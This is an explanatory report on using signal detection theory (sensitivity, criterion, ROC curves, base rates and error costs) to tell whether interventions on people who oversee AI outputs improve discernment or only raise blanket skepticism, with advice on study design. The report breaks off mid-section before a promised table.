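# Discernment or blanket skepticism: how to judge interventions on people who oversee AI

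## Two ways an overseer can catch more errors

In human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI), people check what an AI system produces and step in when something is wrong. For example, a doctor might check a diagnosis that software suggests, a programmer might review code that a language model wrote, or a recruiter might look over a machine's ranking of applicants. In this report, an *overseer* is a person who decides whether to accept or reject an AI output. An output is *flawed* if the overseer should reject it and *sound* if the overseer should accept it.

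Overseers miss many flawed outputs, and researchers have tried several remedies: training overseers, warning them about the system's mistakes, letting them read a debate between two AI systems, and giving them another AI system as a helper. Overseers may catch more errors afterwards for either of two reasons. They may have become better at telling flawed outputs from sound ones, which is discernment, or they may be rejecting more of everything, including sound outputs, which is blanket skepticism. A higher count of caught errors is therefore not enough to conclude that a remedy worked.

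### What overseers do and what they miss

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as deliberate human activity to reduce the risks of using an AI system, and divides it into monitoring and intervening. In one example, an AI tool reads CT scans of the head, highlights regions that may show bleeding and gives a probability for each scan. A radiologist looks for false positives and false negatives, judges whether a wrong output endangers the patient, and changes the report if it does. Others oversee the same tool less directly. A safety officer watches for a slow decline in accuracy over many scans, and a compliance officer can order the developers to retrain the model. Most experiments imitate the radiologist's position, in which the overseer has one output to accept or reject.

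A recent experiment suggests how hard the job is. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 physicians, more than a third of them final-year medical students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI recommendation. The researchers lowered the AI's accuracy with each block of ten recordings, from 90 percent to 60, then 50, then zero. The physicians' accuracy fell from 81 percent in the first block to 58 percent in the last. Half of them also classified each recording before seeing the recommendation, and the accuracy of these unaided classifications did not decline. Afterwards, only six of the 48 reported that the system had become less reliable, and 18 did when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system.

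These results are poor, but percent correct is an awkward measure of them. In the last block, every recommendation was wrong and only two labels were available, so the correct answer was always to reject the AI's. A physician who ignored the recordings and reversed every recommendation would have scored 100 percent there and 10 percent in the first block. If a training course raised the last-block score from 58 to 80 percent, it might have taught physicians to listen more closely, or it might have taught them to distrust the AI. We couldn't tell which from that score, because the last block contains no correct recommendations that a distrustful physician could wrongly reject.

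Testing people on only one kind of item is an old mistake. Wixted (2026) illustrates it with a memory test in the encyclopedia entry *Signal Detection Theory*. A person studies 25 faces, then sees the same 25 again and says "yes, I saw that one" each time. The person may have an excellent memory, or no memory and a habit of saying yes. Telling the two apart requires mixing in unfamiliar faces.

### Four outcomes

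When a test includes both flawed and sound outputs, each of the overseer's decisions has one of four outcomes. Rejecting a flawed output is a *hit*, accepting a flawed output is a *miss*, and rejecting a sound output is a *false alarm*. Textbooks call the fourth outcome, accepting a sound output, a "correct rejection" because the observer correctly denies that a signal is present. That term is confusing here because the overseer is accepting the output, so "sound output accepted" is clearer.

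An overseer who raises a false alarm discards good work and may replace a right answer with a wrong one. This happened in the first block of the heart-sound study, where the physicians scored 81 percent and the AI scored 90 percent. A physician who agreed with the AI every time would have beaten the physicians' average.

Two rates summarize the four counts. The hit rate is the share of flawed outputs that the overseer rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that the overseer rejects. Subtracting each rate from one gives the corresponding acceptance rate.

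Suppose an overseer judges 100 flawed and 100 sound outputs, and rejects 60 of the flawed ones and 20 of the sound ones. To choose between two interventions, A and B, her employer tries each on a group of overseers who start out exactly like her. The results are as follows.

| | Before | After A | After B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed outputs rejected (hits) | 60 | 75 | 75 |
| Flawed outputs accepted (misses) | 40 | 25 | 25 |
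| Sound outputs rejected (false alarms) | 20 | 10 | 34 |
| Sound outputs accepted | 80 | 90 | 66 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.10 | 1.96 | 1.09 |
| Criterion, c | 0.29 | 0.30 | −0.13 |

Overseers catch 15 more errors after either intervention, so an evaluation that counted only caught errors would rate the interventions equally. But overseers also reject fewer sound outputs after A, whereas they reject 14 more after B. The last two rows quantify this difference using measures from signal detection theory.

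### The line between accepting and rejecting

The theory assumes that evidence is noisy. Each output looks more or less wrong to an overseer. Flawed outputs look more wrong on average, but some are fluent and plausible enough to look fine. Some sound outputs look suspicious because they contain an odd step or an unfamiliar fact. A plot of how often each degree of apparent wrongness occurs has two overlapping humps, with sound outputs on the left and flawed outputs on the right. In the simplest version of the theory, both humps are normal distributions (bell curves) with the same spread.

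Because the humps overlap, the overseer can't score perfectly, however careful she is. She has to draw a line on the scale, reject whatever looks more wrong than that, and accept the rest. Her hits are the part of the right-hand hump beyond the line, and her false alarms are the part of the left-hand hump beyond it.

Two things can therefore change. The humps can move apart, so that flawed and sound outputs look less alike to her. Or the line can move while the humps stay where they are. *Sensitivity*, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centers of the two humps, in standard deviations. The *criterion*, c, is the distance from the midpoint between the humps to the line. The formulas are:

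d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. A proportion of 0.5 gives 0, 0.84 gives about 1, and 0.16 gives about −1. Any spreadsheet can compute it, but proportions of exactly 0 or 1 have no z value and need a small correction first.

Before any intervention, the overseer rejects 20 percent of the sound outputs, so her line is 0.842 standard deviations above the center of the sound hump. She rejects 60 percent of the flawed ones, so the line is 0.253 standard deviations below the center of the flawed hump. The two centers are therefore 0.842 + 0.253 = 1.095 standard deviations apart, and d′ is about 1.10. The midpoint between them is about 0.55 above the center of the sound hump and her line is about 0.84 above it, so c is 0.29. Because c is positive, she leans slightly toward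 accepting.

After intervention B, the line lies 0.41 above the center of the sound hump and 0.67 below the center of the flawed one. Those distances add up to 1.09, almost the same as before, so the humps have not moved. The line has moved left past the midpoint, and c is now −0.13, a slight lean toward rejecting. All 15 extra hits come from that shift. After intervention A, the distances are 1.28 and 0.67, which makes d′ 1.96, and c is unchanged. Only A has improved discernment. Whether B might still be worth having depends on how many outputs are flawed and how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm.

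In this example, where half the outputs are flawed, simply counting correct decisions works passably without the theory. The overseer is right on 70 percent of outputs before either intervention, 82.5 percent after A and 70.5 percent after B. But these figures depend on the even split. If only one output in ten were flawed, the same shift in B would lower her score from 78 percent correct to about 67. If nine in ten were flawed, it would raise her score from 62 to about 74, and B would look like a good training program. Percent correct can mislead even with an even split. Wixted compares two people tested on equal numbers of old and new faces. One recognizes 84 percent of the old faces and wrongly claims to know 16 percent of the new ones. The other recognizes 98 percent but wrongly claims to know half of the new ones. They score 84 and 74 percent correct, yet both have a d′ of about 2.0,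 because the second person just says "old" more readily.

### The ROC curve

Intervention B moved the overseer's line to one place, but she could have put it anywhere. With a d′ of 1.10, she raises about 34 false alarms if she sets the line to catch 75 flawed outputs, about 57 if she sets it to catch 90, and about 89 if she sets it to catch 99. At that last setting, she rejects nearly everything. A *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible line. It runs from the corner where she accepts everything to the corner where she rejects everything, and it bows upward in between.

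On this plot, intervention B moves the overseer to a different point on her old curve, while intervention A moves her to a higher curve, where she gets the same number of hits with fewer false alarms.

The area under the curve, or AUC, summarizes the whole curve in one number. It is 0.5 for someone who judges at chance and 1 for someone who never confuses flawed outputs with sound ones. On the bell-curve assumption, the overseer's AUC is about 0.78 before the intervention and after B, and about 0.92 after A. The AUC is the probability that a flawed output picked at random looks more wrong to her than a sound one picked at random. It is therefore also the score she would get in a *forced choice*, a task in which the judge sees two answers side by side and picks the better one. This task doesn't require a line between accepting and rejecting, and Wixted recommends it to researchers who want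 to measure performance without arguing over theory.

To draw the curve, researchers can ask people to rate their confidence on a scale, say from "definitely flawed" to "definitely sound", and treat each step as a possible cutoff, instead of having the same people work under several different instructions. The resulting AUC depends much less than d′ on the assumption of two equally wide bell curves.

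### Which way the signs run

From here on, the "signal" in the formulas is a flawed output, and a hit is a flawed output that the overseer rejects. A negative c means an inclination to reject, and a positive c means an inclination to accept. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a proposal for testing how well people work with AI, uses the same convention, in which correcting an error counts as a hit and changing a true statement counts as a false alarm.

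Many studies of misinformation instead treat true news as the signal, so a hit is a true headline that the reader calls true, and a false alarm is a false headline that the reader calls true. This reverses the sign of c but leaves d′ unchanged. The new hit rate is one minus the old false-alarm rate, and the new false-alarm rate is one minus the old hit rate. Since z(1 − p) = −z(p), this introduces two minus signs, which cancel in the formula for d′ but not in the formula for c. Intervention B's c of −0.13 would be +0.13 in such a study.

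What "conservative" and "liberal" mean in practice also depends on what counts as the signal. Researchers call a positive c "conservative" because the person needs a lot of evidence before reporting a signal, and a negative c "liberal" because the person needs little. A conservative reader tends to call news false when true news is the signal, but a conservative overseer tends to let outputs pass when flawed outputs are the signal. The same confusion can arise in work on AI advice, where *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses a positive c to mean a tendency to reject the advice. It is safer to say which response a person leans toward than to use either adjective.

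Some news studies use "discernment" to mean the difference between people's average ratings of true and false items, which is a different quantity from d′.

### From radar to the oversight of AI

The theory came out of engineering. John Swets, the psychologist who did most to spread it, borrowed the idea from radar experts of the Second World War, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *John Swets*. Radar operators face a simple version of the overseer's problem, because a faint echo may be an aircraft or just noise. Acoustics Today (2021) traces the theory's development to the University of Michigan's Electronic Defense Group in the 1950s, where Wesley Peterson and Ted Birdsall wrote mathematical papers about ideal detectors and Spike Tanner applied the results to human perception. *A decision-making theory of visual detection* (Tanner and Swets, 1954) deals with people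 looking for a flash of light against a uniform background. Medicine adopted the ROC curve for diagnostic tests in the 1970s and 1980s, and machine-learning engineers now routinely use it to evaluate classifiers.

In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose applying all this to people who oversee AI. They argue that oversight can be effective only if overseers reliably detect errors, by which they mean both inaccurate and unfair outputs. They define sensitivity as how well people detect errors. Response bias, their term for what c measures, is the tendency to report an error given some perceived evidence of one.

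Hits and false alarms are straightforward to count for inaccurate outputs, because the scan either shows a bleed or does not. They are harder to count for unfair ones, because someone must first choose a standard of fairness. Suppose a hiring system shortlists fewer women than men. Its output is flawed if the standard is equal selection rates, but it may be sound if the standard is only that equally qualified applicants get equal treatment. If it is sound by the second standard, an overseer who rejects it scores a hit by the first and a false alarm by the second.

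Langer and colleagues expect features of the task, the system and the person to influence sensitivity and response bias, and they give examples of each for detecting unfairness. A later framework by Gaube and colleagues, who include Langer and Baum, lists in more detail what can go wrong in monitoring. The relevant cues may be hidden, late or scattered over several systems. The overseer may miss them because of a bad interface, too little time, flagging attention or poor training. Or she may notice them but misjudge what they mean, perhaps because of her prior beliefs, her experience or the perceived costs of errors and interventions. Hidden cues and bad interfaces would probably lower sensitivity, since they leave the overseer with less to go on, while perceived costs would probably shift mainly the criterion. Prior beliefs could plausibly do either. These expectations follow from the theory,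 and each still needs to be tested.

There is some evidence about unfairness, though not from AI. *Detecting Gender Discrimination* (2026) reports a series of studies in which people judged whether discrimination had occurred in companies. The extent of the harm had a small effect on their sensitivity and a large effect on their response bias. If the same holds for AI outputs, a briefing that emphasizes the harm of unfair decisions will mostly change how readily overseers report unfairness, and will do little to help them tell unfair decisions from fair ones.

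An AI system's recommendations can also move the criterion. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a certain theme was present in each set. Some people had no help. Others got recommendations from GPT-4 that were right 70 percent of the time, either alone, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring other interpretations. Another group got evidence to explore but no recommendation. The signal in this study is a theme that is actually present, so c describes how readily people say "present", not how readily they reject the AI. Compared with people who had no help, c was lower by 0.19 with recommendations alone, by 0.34 with explanations added and by 0.21 with the exploration tools. It did not differ significantly for the group that got only evidence. Neither overall accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the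 groups, so comparing accuracy alone would have missed the shift in c.

The paper's term for this, "hidden bias", is a little strong. Participants' baseline c was 1.16, a marked reluctance to say "present", and the recommendations brought them closer to the neutral point. The shift in c is a firmer finding than the lack of a detected difference in sensitivity (d′), because each person judged only ten items in the training phase and ten in the test phase. That is few for estimating d′, and the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

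Langer, Baum and Schlicker note that laws and ethical guidelines in many places call for "effective" human oversight, meaning oversight that reliably reduces the risks of using AI. A prominent example is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires the designers of high-risk systems to build them so that "they can be effectively overseen by natural persons". According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the requirement takes effect on 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems under the Act's Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I. The EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2025), reads "effective" as having a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. By that reading, it is not enough for a human to be present or to object often.

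There is no settled way for an auditor to establish effectiveness. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a range of methods, from checklists to experiments. A checklist might ask whether someone has made the overseer aware that people tend to trust AI outputs too much, a tendency Article 14 mentions. An employer could meet that requirement with a warning, but the warning could have the effect of intervention A, of intervention B, or none. An experiment, in which overseers work with a system for some time while the auditor records which errors they detect, tests effectiveness much more directly. But the auditor would have to record false alarms too, because overseers would score 75 out of 100 on detected errors after either intervention.

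## Deciding which change is wanted

Whether intervention B, which made overseers reject more of everything, is worth using depends on two facts about the workplace that testing the overseer can't reveal. These are the *base rate*, or share of outputs that are flawed, and how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm.

Suppose an overseer checks 1,000 outputs, of which 5 percent are flawed. Before B, she catches 30 of the 50 flawed outputs and wrongly rejects 190 of the 950 sound ones. After B, she catches 37.5 on average and wrongly rejects 323. B adds 7.5 caught errors and 133 false alarms, so it is worthwhile for her employer only if a miss does more than about 18 times as much harm as a false alarm. If half the outputs are flawed, the same shift adds 75 caught errors and 70 false alarms, and B is worthwhile even if a miss does slightly less harm than a false alarm. If only 1 percent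 are flawed, a miss has to do about 92 times as much harm.

An employer who can't quantify the harm from either error can often still decide, because she only needs to know whether the ratio is above or below 18. If a false alarm wastes ten minutes, missing a typo in an internal memo and missing a brain hemorrhage clearly put the ratio on opposite sides of 18.

### The best place for the line

When a single output looks somewhat wrong, the overseer should reject it if accepting it has a higher expected harm than rejecting it. Accepting does harm only if the output is flawed, so the expected harm of accepting is the probability that the output is flawed times the harm of a miss. The expected harm of rejecting is the probability that the output is sound times the harm of a false alarm.

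Those probabilities depend on the base rate and on how the output looks. The *likelihood ratio* expresses how it looks: it is the number of times more common this degree of apparent wrongness is among flawed outputs than among sound ones. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the output is flawed equal the likelihood ratio times the ratio of flawed to sound outputs overall. Rearranging, she should reject when the likelihood ratio exceeds

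β* = (share sound ÷ share flawed) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

*Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) credits this result to a 1954 paper by Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, and gives a version that also counts the benefits of correct decisions. The "cost of a false alarm" is then the difference in value between wrongly rejecting a sound output and rightly accepting it, and the cost of a miss is defined the same way.

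To convert β* into a criterion, put zero at the midpoint between the two humps, so that their centers are at −d′/2 and +d′/2. At any point x, the height of the flawed hump divided by the height of the sound one is e raised to the power d′x. Setting this equal to β* and taking logarithms gives

c* = ln(β*) ÷ d′

With 5 percent flawed and a miss 19 times as bad as a false alarm, β* is 19 × 1/19 = 1. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so the best line is at the midpoint. The overseer started at 0.29, too inclined to accept, so some extra caution would help her. But B moves her too far, past the midpoint to −0.13.

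The table below gives the total cost of several policies over the same 1,000 outputs, counting each false alarm as 1.

| | Miss costs 1 | Miss costs 19 | Miss costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 50 | 950 | 5,000 |
| Reject everything | 950 | 950 | 950 |
| Overseer before | 210 | 570 | 2,190 |
| After B | 336 | 561 | 1,573 |
| Best line at her original d′ | 50 | 555 | 890 |
| After A | 108 | 333 | 1,345 |

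Overshooting does little damage in the middle column. B still saves 9 of the 15 units that a perfectly placed line would save, because losses change slowly near the best line. In the left-hand column, the overseer does more harm than good even before B, and her employer would do better to accept everything. In the right-hand column, B is a large improvement, but rejecting everything would be better still. An overseer with a d′ of 1.10 is useful mainly when neither blanket policy is clearly right.

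Intervention A, which improved discernment, beats B in every column, but where the line is set still matters. When a miss counts as a loss of 100, moving the line to its best place after A would cut the loss from 1,345 to about 600.

Organizations often leave a threshold alone when the setting changes. Swets and colleagues describe HIV blood tests whose manufacturers chose thresholds for screening donated blood and kept them when doctors began using the tests to diagnose people. Estimated infections per 100,000 people ranged from 30 among low-risk blood donors to 45,000 among visitors to methadone clinics. If the harm from each kind of error stayed the same, the best threshold β would fall from about 3,000 to near 1 across that range.

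Two of these tests had the same overall accuracy (AUC 0.97) but different thresholds. One caught 95 percent of infections and wrongly flagged 17 percent of uninfected samples, and the other caught 92 percent and wrongly flagged 5 percent. On those figures, the test that flags more samples is the better choice at a methadone clinic if a missed infection is at least about five times as bad as a false positive. For low-risk donors, a missed infection would have to be about 13,000 times as bad.

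### The case for discernment

Researchers who study misinformation have argued over the same choice. Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023), in *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*, object to experiments that show people only false content and count any drop in belief as a success. They think people should aim for accurate beliefs, and that rejecting true information often means holding a false belief. For example, someone who disbelieves an accurate report that a vaccine works may conclude that it doesn't.

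The same is true of many AI outputs. When a tool labels a scan as "bleeding" or "no bleeding", a doctor who rejects a correct label gives the patient a wrong one. So a false alarm does the same kind of harm as a miss, and may do as much. If the two are equally harmful and 5 percent of labels are wrong, the left-hand column of the table applies, and B makes a bad situation worse.

Guay and colleagues also point out that true news is far more common than false news on social media. An intervention that lowers belief in both equally will therefore mostly affect belief in true news, and may do more harm than good. They add that some disinformation campaigns may aim to create general distrust rather than any particular false belief, and an intervention that spreads skepticism would help those campaigns.

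Guay and colleagues recommend making discernment the main outcome, which in their paper usually means the average rating of true items minus the average rating of false ones. They say researchers should then look at each kind of item separately to see what produced the change. Because this measure weights the two kinds of item equally, they ask researchers who prefer other weights to write them down before the experiment. They also accept that some interventions may legitimately aim to reduce belief in false content, whatever happens to belief in true content.

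Equal weighting can treat one kind of error as much worse than the other. When people answer only "true" or "false", the difference between the two averages is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, which medical researchers call Youden's index. Smits (2010) shows in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* that choosing a threshold by this index assumes a relative weight for misses and false alarms that depends on the base rate. At a base rate of 25 percent, one miss counts as much as three false alarms, and at 5 percent it counts as much as 19. At 75 percent, one false alarm counts as much as three misses. B scores very slightly higher on the index (0.41 against 0.40) wherever it is used, although its actual value varies greatly from setting to setting.

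### The case for caution

Some misses do enough harm to outweigh many false alarms. In *A focus shift in the evaluation of misinformation interventions*, Tay, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2023) imagine a news source that is accurate 90 percent of the time and spreads misinformation about a minority group the other 10 percent. An intervention that raised trust in this source would look highly effective if evaluators counted only true and false beliefs, but it could lead to discrimination and violence. Tay and colleagues want evaluators to establish the base rate of misinformation where they plan to use an intervention, and to consider harms beyond false belief. They also warn that forceful measures against fairly harmless misinformation may do more harm than good, so considering these harms can also count against caution.

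The threshold for raising an alarm should depend on how rare the problem is as well as how serious a miss would be. When inspectors check aircraft wings for cracks, a miss endangers lives while a false alarm wastes money. Swets and colleagues note that this favors reporting a crack on slight evidence, but that cracks are so rare that even a moderate or strict threshold tends to produce an unworkable number of false alarms.

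Caution is easier to defend when rejecting an output only sends it to someone else for review. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), a paper on combining probability estimates, gives a rule under which the system sends an AI answer for human review when the probability of a fault exceeds the cost of a review divided by the loss from releasing a faulty answer. If the probability is 30 percent, a review is worthwhile when it costs 20 percent of that loss but not when it costs 40 percent. Reviewers make mistakes too, so *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) raises the threshold by the chance that the item is still wrong after review.

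Suppose that after intervention B, a reliable second reviewer spends ten minutes on each rejected output. At a 5 percent base rate, B sends the reviewer about 140 more outputs, which take about 23 hours to review and yield 7.5 more confirmed errors, or about three hours per error. That would be worth the time if the error were a wrong drug dose, but not if it were a clumsy sentence.

Many false alarms may remain even after a second check. Swets and colleagues cite an estimate for screening a company's employees for HIV, with about 3 infections per 1,000 people. Even after positive results on both a screening test and a more conclusive confirmatory test, the estimated probability of infection was only 13 percent. False alarms can also make people respond more slowly to real ones, or lead an organization to turn a warning system off. The US Federal Aviation Administration once ordered airliners'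 collision-warning devices shut down because they were distracting pilots and air traffic controllers.

The remaining argument for caution is that overseers may trust AI too much to begin with. If so, a shift toward rejecting corrects an existing error, as the first part of B's shift did when the penalty for a miss was 19. But research on news suggests that we can't assume people start out too trusting.

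### Where people start

*Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) pooled 303 effect sizes from 67 articles, covering 194,438 participants in 40 countries. The participants rated the accuracy of both true and false news without receiving any intervention. They rated true news as more accurate by 1.12 standard deviations (Cohen's d, not d′). They also erred toward skepticism by 0.32, meaning that their ratings of true news fell further below the top of the scale than their ratings of false news rose above the bottom. Both findings also held for d′ and c in the studies for which Pfänder and Altay had raw data.

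Pfänder and Altay conclude that there may be more to gain from getting people to accept true news than from getting them to reject more false news. If their result holds for the people an intervention is meant for, those people already err toward skepticism, and a general increase in skepticism would worsen that error.

However, the result depends on which news people saw. Most of the studies took their false items from fact-checking websites such as Snopes and PolitiFact, where some falsehoods are easier to recognize than others. In three papers, researchers instead collected headlines automatically as news outlets published them, then had people and fact-checkers rate them soon afterwards. These papers contributed 53 effect sizes from 10,170 participants, all in the United States. The participants showed less discernment than the overall average, and credulity instead of skepticism.

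AI outputs probably resemble those fresh headlines more than the fact-checked ones. No fact-checker has picked out the flawed outputs beforehand, and a model's errors usually come in the same fluent style as its correct answers. An employee using software that her employer chose and paid for also has less reason to start out suspicious than a news reader does. Trust in news is low in many countries, and Pfänder and Altay found more skepticism when headlines came with a picture, as on social media. I would therefore not assume the 0.32 applies to overseers of AI, though I have no measurement showing that it doesn't.

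The heart-sound experiment allows a rough estimate of c for the physicians. They rejected 58 percent of the wrong recommendations in the last block, and their score of 81 percent in the first block implies that they rejected between 10 and 21 percent of the correct ones there. If the two blocks are comparable, c was between about 0.3 and 0.5, which means the physicians leaned toward accepting recommendations.

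Despite that lean, the physicians were too suspicious in the first block. With one recommendation in ten wrong and both errors equally bad, the best c would have been at least 1.5. In the last block, where they should have rejected everything, they were far too trusting. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* defines over-reliance as a criterion too lenient for the stakes and reflexive suspicion as one too strict.

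An average can also hide large differences between people. Among the participants whose individual ratings Pfänder and Altay could analyze, 59 percent leaned toward skepticism and 35 percent toward credulity. Swets and colleagues describe a US Air Force study from the 1970s in which aircraft inspectors varied even more. Researchers took 149 metal specimens to 17 bases, where 121 technicians looked for cracks with ultrasound. The technicians' false alarm rates ranged from zero to nearly 100 percent. Telling all of them to be more careful would have helped some and made others worse.

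### Matching the remedy to the cause

In *A Signal-Detection Framework for Misinformation Interventions*, Gawronski, Nahon and Ng argue that researchers should find out why people accept false information before designing a remedy. They distinguish three causes. People may be unable to tell true from false, may accept claims too readily whether or not they are true, or may show *myside bias*, accepting claims that fit their beliefs more readily than claims that don't.

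Two overseers who miss the same number of errors can need different remedies. Suppose each misses half of the flawed outputs, but one has a d′ of 2 and the other 0.5. A warning lowers both overseers' thresholds for rejecting an output by one standard deviation, so both catch 84 percent of the flawed outputs. The false-alarm rate rises from 2 to 16 percent for the more discerning overseer and from 31 to 69 percent for the other. The warning suits the first overseer, whose threshold was the problem, while the second needs better evidence or training.

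Gawronski and colleagues illustrate this with a study of American Democrats and Republicans. When participants judged whether political claims were true, they distinguished true claims from false ones well. They were much more reluctant to share a claim than to call it true, but their sharing decisions distinguished true from false at a level not significantly different from chance.

Myside bias was strong in both tasks. Pfänder and Altay similarly found that people were no worse at discerning true from false when news favored the other political side, but they were more skeptical of all of it, by 0.78 standard deviations. An overseer could have an equivalent bias. A recruiter, for example, might accept rankings that match her first impressions with little scrutiny and examine the others closely. A general warning might lead her to reject more of the rankings she already distrusts while still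 accepting the rest.

Gawronski and colleagues propose checking first whether an intervention reduces acceptance of false information, and then whether it does so by changing sensitivity, the overall threshold or myside bias. They don't require every intervention to raise sensitivity, since sensitivity may not be the problem, but they say none should lower it. That is a good aim but too strict a rule for choosing among the available interventions. In the earlier example, when a miss costs 100, an intervention that lowered d′ from 1.10 to 1.00 and moved c to −1.3 would cut the total cost from 2,190 to about 930.

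Their approach requires true and false test items, with some of each fitting the participants' beliefs and some conflicting with them. The difference in c between the conflicting and the fitting items measures myside bias. To test the recruiter, an evaluator would need sound and flawed rankings, with some of each agreeing with her impressions of the applicants and some conflicting with them.

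## Designing a study that can tell the two apart

Suppose a law firm wants to know whether a one-hour course makes its staff better at checking contract summaries written by AI. Staff accept or reject some summaries before the course and others after it. This design can make blanket skepticism look like discernment, or hide a real improvement. Most of the examples below come from misinformation research, where critics have reanalyzed several such studies.

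### Choosing the outputs

The firm needs plenty of sound summaries as well as flawed ones. In a 2020 study by Basol and colleagues, people rated 18 false posts and only three true ones before and after playing *Bad News*, a browser game in which players pose as producers of fake news. The game is a form of inoculation, training that shows people weakened examples of manipulation so that they recognize it later. Basol and colleagues reported that players believed the false posts less afterwards, but left the true posts out of their paper. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalyzed the data with ROC curves and found that players also believed the true posts less and had not become significantly better at telling true posts from false ones.

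Three true items are also too few for a precise estimate, because the precision of d′ depends heavily on the number of items of the scarcer kind. The overseer from the earlier sections rejects 60 percent of flawed outputs and 20 percent of sound ones. If she judges ten of each, the standard error of her d′ is roughly 0.6. With 18 flawed outputs and two sound ones, it is about 1.05, almost as large as her d′. The firm would create the opposite imbalance if it copied its own workplace, where perhaps one summary in 20 is flawed. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* warns that a checking task with few errors often produces rates of exactly 0 or 1, and recommends estimating sensitivity across several tasks. An even split is close to ideal for measuring d′. The firm can use its real base rate later, when it weighs misses against false alarms.

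Someone must also establish which summaries are flawed. Suppose the firm's answer key is wrong about one in ten flawed summaries and one in ten sound ones. An employee who correctly rejects a flawed summary that the key marks as sound is then scored as having raised a false alarm. If the course works as well as intervention A did, it raises d′ from 1.10 to 1.96, but the firm would measure a rise from 0.86 to 1.46, which understates the gain by about 30 percent.

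Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, avoided doubtful labels by planting the errors themselves. Their overseers were five language models, but the method would work with people too. Each of the 19 tasks contained a request, such as one for the best French restaurant in Nashville with good food, good service and a modest price, along with customer reviews and an AI recommendation. Each task had two versions, one recommending a restaurant that met every requirement and the other a restaurant that failed exactly one.

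Pairing the versions this way also matches flawed and sound outputs on topic, length and style. Without this matching, the flawed summaries could be clumsier, and a course that teaches staff to distrust clumsy writing would then raise their measured d′ without helping them at work. The firm can check for this by asking staff what is wrong with each summary they reject. If they reject more flawed summaries after the course but correctly identify no more flaws, the extra hits probably come from suspicion or a stylistic cue. Chen and colleagues also recorded what their models said was wrong, and in 98 percent of hits the models named the requirement that the restaurant had failed.

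Finally, the items must leave room for ratings to change in both directions. Roozenbeek and van der Linden's 2019 study of *Bad News* used two true headlines, one about Brexit and one about President Trump's plan for a border wall, that almost everyone already believed. They averaged 6.10 on a seven-point reliability scale before the game. The false headlines averaged 2.61. These were invented stories that readers couldn't be sure about, such as a delay to *Game of Thrones*. After the game, the AUC of the 13,564 players in the reanalysis rose slightly, from 0.88 to 0.91. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham doubt that this was discernment. Belief in the Brexit headline was unlikely to change, so a general increase in skepticism would have lowered only the ratings of the false headlines.

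Scores can also start too close to the bottom of a scale to fall much. *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation* (Roozenbeek, Traberg and van der Linden, 2022) tested the game on real posts. One false post about the coronavirus averaged just 1.88 beforehand and fell by 0.10, compared with 0.35 for the false posts overall. Chen and colleagues' models had the opposite problem, as they caught over 99 percent of the planted errors from the start. The experiment could show that a longer account of the AI's supposed checks led some models to reject more correct answers (up from 58 to 96 percent in the worst case), but not whether such accounts help or hinder with errors that are harder to find.

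The usual precaution is a pretest. *A Practical Guide to Doing Behavioral Research on Fake News and Misinformation* (Pennycook, Binnendyk and colleagues, 2021) includes a pretest of news headlines as an example of best practice. The law firm could try its summaries on a few employees who won't be in the study and discard any summary that nearly everyone gets right or nearly everyone gets wrong.

### An untreated group

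People's scores can change between two tests for reasons unrelated to training. People may get tired or get used to the task, or the second test may be easier. The firm should therefore choose at random who takes the course, and test everyone on the same schedule.

In one experiment with *Go Viral!*, a similar game about COVID-19 misinformation, 151 people distinguished true from false posts better a week after playing than they had before the game. But 235 people who had played Tetris instead also improved. Without this comparison group, the result would have looked like a delayed benefit of *Go Viral!*. The follow-up test used new posts, and Modirrousta-Galian and Higham conclude that these were easier to tell apart.

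Tetris is not an ideal comparison, however, because its players see no misinformation. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025) make this point in *Re-examining the bad news game* and would prefer a control group that gets the same material and game elements without the training. In the law firm, the control group could spend the hour reading the same summaries as the trained group, without being taught to find flaws.

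Another option is to skip the first test. In *Effects of inductive learning and gamification on news veracity discernment*, Modirrousta-Galian, Higham and Seabrooke (2023) randomly assigned 282 people to different kinds of training or to none, then tested everyone once. This rules out any effect of practice on an earlier test. But nobody serves as their own baseline, so this design usually needs more people.

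### Swapping the test sets

If staff see the same summaries before and after the course, they may remember them. If they see different ones, the second set may be easier. The solution is to *counterbalance* the sets by giving half the staff set 1 before the course and set 2 after it, and the other half the reverse.

Suppose untrained staff have a d′ of 1.1 on set 1 and 1.4 on set 2, and the course has no effect. Staff who take set 1 before the course and set 2 after it appear to gain 0.3, and staff who take the sets in the opposite order appear to lose 0.3. If the two groups are the same size, the average change is zero, which is correct. If the course adds 0.2, the groups show a gain of 0.5 and a loss of 0.1, which average to 0.2.

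Roozenbeek and colleagues found this pattern in the second experiment of their 2022 paper. They gave 968 players two sets of headlines in one of two orders. The table shows how accurate players rated the true headlines on a seven-point scale.

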